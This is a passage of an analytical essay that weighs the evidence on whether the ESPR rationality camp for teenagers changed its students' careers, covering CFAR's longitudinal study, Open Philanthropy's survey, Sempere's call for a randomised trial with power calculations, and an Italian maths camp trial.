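Sempere had some reason to suspect that an expensive format might add little. He thought it quite likely that courses in Nonviolent Communication, a method for talking about feelings and needs, were not significantly more effective than the book, though the courses cost about $3,000 and the book $15. He also doubted that anyone could acquire CFAR's mental habits in a four-day workshop, and noted that CFAR stressed how long they take to learn. A cheap course spread over several months might suit that kind of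 learning better than an intense two-week camp.

According to Sempere, some CFAR instructors strongly believed that teaching in person works much better. They relied on their own experience, and perhaps on a small randomised trial from 2012 that Sempere couldn't find. Their experience deserves some weight because they had watched many people try to learn this material, but people who teach mostly in person don't see how the same students would have done with a recording.

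Sempere wanted to test the assumption because a cheap course would cost little to try. Its results would be harder to judge. Suppose an online course cost $250 a student, a twentieth of a $5,000 place. To match, per dollar, a camp that changed 5% of students' careers, it would need to change only one in 400. The organisers would have to teach thousands of students and follow them for years to find out whether it had.

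The better argument for meeting in person is that much of what students valued happened outside the classes. One student who returned as a junior counsellor told Sempere that a lot of good techniques came "from just interacting with people" at the camp. Shen thought two of the best activities in 2017 were short talks by the students and an exercise in which they went out into London to persuade companies to do nice things for them. A recording can't replace these activities, but they don't need an expensive venue. A day camp in one city could offer both for much less, but it would lose the mix of countries that many students told Shen was one of the best things about ESPR.

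## Evidence that the camp changed its students' lives

Nobody has published a comparison of ESPR's students with similar teenagers who didn't attend, so outsiders can't tell how many careers the camp changed. They have the opinions of students and staff, a study of CFAR's workshops for adults, and a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020. This evidence is consistent with a camp that changes several lives a year, but also with one that gives very able teenagers a good two weeks and changes little else.

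### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In its 2016 explanation of the pilot grant, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to know afterwards whether EuroSPARC had attracted a good group of students, whether they had enjoyed it, and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had been successful overall. It doesn't seem to have published any answers. The closest substitute is Owen Shen's estimate that about two thirds of the students benefited, but Shen worked for the camp and was describing the following year.

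Even good answers to these questions would have been weak evidence that the camp changed its students' lives, because none of them was about the difference between what students went on to do and what they would have done without the camp. Students can enjoy a camp that has no lasting effect on them, and instructors don't see what happens in the years that follow. A strong group of students shows that recruitment went well, but it also makes later successes harder to attribute to the camp, because abler students would achieve more anyway.

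Open Philanthropy wanted to know how many changes of plan among alumni of CFAR's adult workshops were due to CFAR. When deciding whether to renew its grant, it intended to consider whether CFAR had published such figures. It set no similar test for the camp, perhaps because the camp was a small part of the grant and its students were years away from choosing a job.

### What students say

*On an RCT for ESPR* quotes the student who came back in 2018 as a junior counsellor. The student thought that betting and prediction markets had made participants less overconfident, and that constantly being asked for examples had stopped them from hiding behind abstract terms. The student also valued the company of smart, ambitious people. Talking to the instructors "might have" led many participants to consider founding a startup or working on AI alignment, which they wouldn't have thought about seriously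 before.

This is a believable account of how the camp could change someone, but it doesn't name anyone who changed course. The student spent 15 minutes writing it, and people who come back to help at a camp are probably among those who liked it most.

The student also thought that the previous year's group had heard more about catastrophic risks. Sempere added that no speaker at the 2018 camp, in Edinburgh, came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied such risks. The camp did include a panel on AI risk. Sempere estimated that about 10% of conversations were about effective altruism and catastrophic risk. If that's right, the part of the camp that mattered most to its funder was fairly small that year.

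Another problem with profiles of successful alumni is that the students were exceptional before they arrived. Suppose ten of 30 students become researchers. If nine of them would have done so anyway, the camp produced only one researcher, but the profiles would read much the same as if it had produced all ten.

### CFAR's study of its adult workshops

CFAR had better data on adults. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared people's survey answers from about a week before a four-day workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

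Their satisfaction with life rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount. The largest gain, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how people planned and finished projects. Keys advised putting less weight on some of this, because people may be keener to say they anticipate obstacles after a workshop that teaches it's good to do so.

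The study found no significant change in cognitive biases, though its tests were too weak to rule one out. Participants' incomes and working hours didn't change significantly either.

The biggest weakness is that there was no control group. Keys explained that a randomised study would have been expensive, because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them out for a year. Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether some of the improvement came from a new job, a new relationship or getting older. Keys looked for signs of this and found few. Most of the traits that improved don't normally rise during people's twenties, and people who answered the second survey later had not improved more than those who answered sooner. Missing replies could also have inflated the results. If everyone who dropped out had stayed the same, the gain in life satisfaction would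 fall to about 0.12.

These are sensible checks, but Sempere still worried that the error could be large. Teaching slides from MIT's Poverty Action Lab, which specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programs, showed that other methods could give an effect four or five times as large as a trial did, or a similarly large one in the wrong direction. If CFAR's figure were four times too high, the true gain in life satisfaction would be about 0.04.

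Applying the results to ESPR adds further uncertainty. Sempere expected the evidence on the workshops and the camp to be closely correlated, much as a teaching method that works in India might also work in Kenya. But Keys's defence is weaker for teenagers, who change a great deal between 17 and 18 whatever they do in the summer. A before-and-after study of ESPR would therefore be harder to trust than one of 27-year-olds. Keys also didn't focus on participants' impact on the world, which was Open Philanthropy's main reason for paying.

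### Did alumni turn up in the work the funder cared about?

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing longtermist work, or were interested in it, about what had helped bring them to it. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was invitation-only and went to people whose careers seemed likely to do unusual good. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, and Rose guessed that a typical respondent spent about three hours on the questions.

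The best evidence for ESPR comes from a call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy described some of the results. It wrote that "several respondents", people it considered promising, had found SPARC and ESPR helpful and would recommend them to similar people. But it didn't say how many there were or which camp they had attended, and SPARC had been running for longer.

Rose's written discussion of what helped the respondents doesn't mention either camp. The survey asked about 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, but Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure because it feared readers would judge the low scorers too harshly. CFAR did fairly well, thanks to its main workshops and the programs it ran with MIRI.

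The survey also came early for ESPR. Students from the 2016 pilot were about 20 to 23 by then, and Rose found that people typically took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention after first encountering these ideas. So a low score for the camp in 2020 would have been weak evidence against it.

A larger problem is that the survey is, in Rose's words, "primarily data about success stories". It left out almost everyone who attended such a program and then did something else, or who disliked the ideas and dropped them. Even if five respondents had credited ESPR, a donor would need to know what those five would have done without it, and what became of the other hundred or so students who had attended by then.

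On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age to first hear about these ideas, often because they could then have chosen their university subject differently. Their median age when they did first hear about them was 20, and 27% of those who answered had heard about them by 18, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that people may misremember how receptive they were as teenagers, but still counted the answers in favour of reaching students at school. This supports ESPR's choice of age group, though a book or a school club could reach the same students.

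Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey of effective altruists found little trace of the camps. Of the 183 people who chose "Other" when asked how they first heard of the movement, two named SPARC. But Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, reported knowing a decent number of SPARC and ESPR alumni who had gone on to work directly on the movement's priorities. Buck added that it's hard to establish what caused this. Some of the post's points came from Claire Zabel, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to ESPR, so the post may roughly reflect how the funder saw the evidence.

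### Sempere's criticism

Sempere had argued for better evidence in 2018. *On the cost effectiveness of ESPR* addressed the argument to Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2016 grant, and Sempere then revised it as *On an RCT for ESPR*. Both drafts are unfinished and are best read as an insider's working notes. The first has an empty heading for student profiles, and the second includes a note about whether to scrap a whole section.

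Sempere found the reasoning behind the camp "fundamentally solid". The reasoning was that bright students would learn some useful techniques and spend time among people who question their own plans, so some might make better choices. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee results. Sempere's examples included Roundabout Water Solutions, a charity whose playground roundabouts pumped water as children spun them. The idea sounded excellent but worked badly. Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas that CFAR had counted among its successes, had also failed.

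In the drafts, Sempere asked readers to imagine the same evidence coming from an organisation they had no reason to like. The Center for Nonviolent Communication also has a plausible theory and many enthusiastic testimonials. Of the 13 studies in a review of its method, seven had a control group, but none assigned people to groups at random. Sempere saw no reason to judge CFAR's testimonials less strictly.

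Sempere concluded only that the evidence was too weak to recommend expanding the camp, not that donors should stop paying for it. Open Philanthropy did pay for an expansion in 2022.

Sempere also warned that Open Philanthropy might be creating "perverse incentives". If a funder accepts case studies now instead of waiting two or three years for stronger evidence, the organisers have little reason to run a test that might embarrass them. They have even less if the funder treats every attempt to improve the program as an admission of failure. The incentive is real, but it's less clear how far Open Philanthropy deserved the criticism. It never publicly asked ESPR for a comparison group, though it had asked CFAR to publish figures on its impact and later put a lot of work into the 2020 survey. It doesn't seem to have published a reply to Sempere, and the drafts don't show whether Beckstead read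 them.

### The proposed trial

Sempere wanted a randomised trial. The camp would select more suitable applicants than it had room for, draw lots for the places and survey everyone later. Because the draw alone would decide who was offered a place, a difference between the two groups too large to be chance would probably come from the camp. One version, borrowed from the Poverty Action Lab, would let those who lost the draw attend the next year and serve as the control group until then. This is kinder to applicants but leaves only a year for a clean comparison, which is too short to see the camp's effect on careers.

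ESPR's size makes any such trial slow. *Power calculations* works out the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect, using a significance level of 5% and a power of 90%. In other words, if the camp did nothing, the trial would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time, and if there were a real effect of the given size, the trial would find it nine times in ten. With n₁ campers and n₂ controls, the smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations, is roughly

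3.24 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 3.24 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 1.28, for the power. Because of the square root, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

In Sempere's pessimistic case, a third of the students don't answer the surveys and each year adds 20 people to each group. In the optimistic case, each year adds 30 campers and 60 controls, all of whom reply.

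| Years of camps | Smallest detectable effect, pessimistic | Smallest detectable effect, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

An effect of 1.05 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 85% of the group, which is a lot to expect from a two-week camp. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 525 campers and as many controls, or about 18 years of camps at 30 students a year. With two controls per camper, it would still take 13 years. Detecting an effect as small as CFAR's gain in life satisfaction would take about 24 years with one control per camper.

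Sempere was more hopeful, and thought three years would be enough to detect an effect that would justify the camp's cost. That might be true of something the camp teaches directly, such as judging how confident to be in an answer, but it's much less likely for careers. Suppose 5% of similar students would go on to work on catastrophic risks without the camp, and the camp raised that to 10%. Many longtermists might think that well worth the cost, but a trial would need about 580 students in each group to detect the change reliably, which would take more than 19 years of camps.

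The camp could finish the trial sooner by also surveying applicants before the draw. If their earlier and later scores were strongly correlated (0.7, say), it would need only about half as many students. Sempere suggested adding SPARC once the trial had worked at ESPR. FABRIC could now pool students from its own camps, which together probably took about 105 a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate it would reach 525 students in five years, though the result would be an average over camps that teach different things.

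### A maths camp that ran such a trial

*Mathematics camps* (Aparicio Fenoll, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni, 2021) shows that a trial of this kind is practical. It examines a three-day camp in the mountains near Turin, Italy, where students aged 14 to 18 work in teams on advanced problems. Teachers at 48 high schools normally choose the best mathematicians in each class. For the study, they named one more student per class than they had places for, and the researchers drew lots to decide who stayed behind.

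The teachers had opposed leaving places empty, and the camp stayed full. Most students who lost the draw could attend the following year, and those who would be too old could go to a summer school at the University of Turin instead. ESPR could copy this design if it has more good applicants than places.

The teachers named 2,125 students. The researchers excluded classes in which a control student had replaced someone who dropped out, and students who missed either questionnaire. That left 988 campers and 400 controls. By the formula above, a trial of this size can detect an effect of about 0.19, but ESPR would need 33 years to teach 988 students.

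One week after the camp, the campers scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a short maths test, which means they solved about 0.2 more problems out of five. They also rated themselves as less neurotic and more extroverted. The share who said they intended to go to university rose by 6.7 percentage points, but the camp had no significant effect on plans to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

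That last result is the most relevant to ESPR, because Open Philanthropy hoped to influence what students would work on. The Italian camp made its students a little better at mathematics but didn't noticeably move them towards mathematical subjects. However, it wasn't designed to change their careers, and it was much shorter than ESPR.

Students with lower school marks in maths gained more. The researchers estimated that a student with a perfect mark of ten would have gained almost nothing on the test, but the test was so easy that the best students had little room to improve. ESPR recruits exceptionally able students, so measuring their gains would require harder tests.

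Aparicio Fenoll and colleagues left lasting effects to future research. The control students in their trial were offered a place the following year, and if many accepted, a later comparison of the two groups wouldn't cleanly measure the camp's effect. To learn whether ESPR changes careers, the organisers would have to turn some suitable applicants away permanently and stay in touch with them for perhaps ten years.
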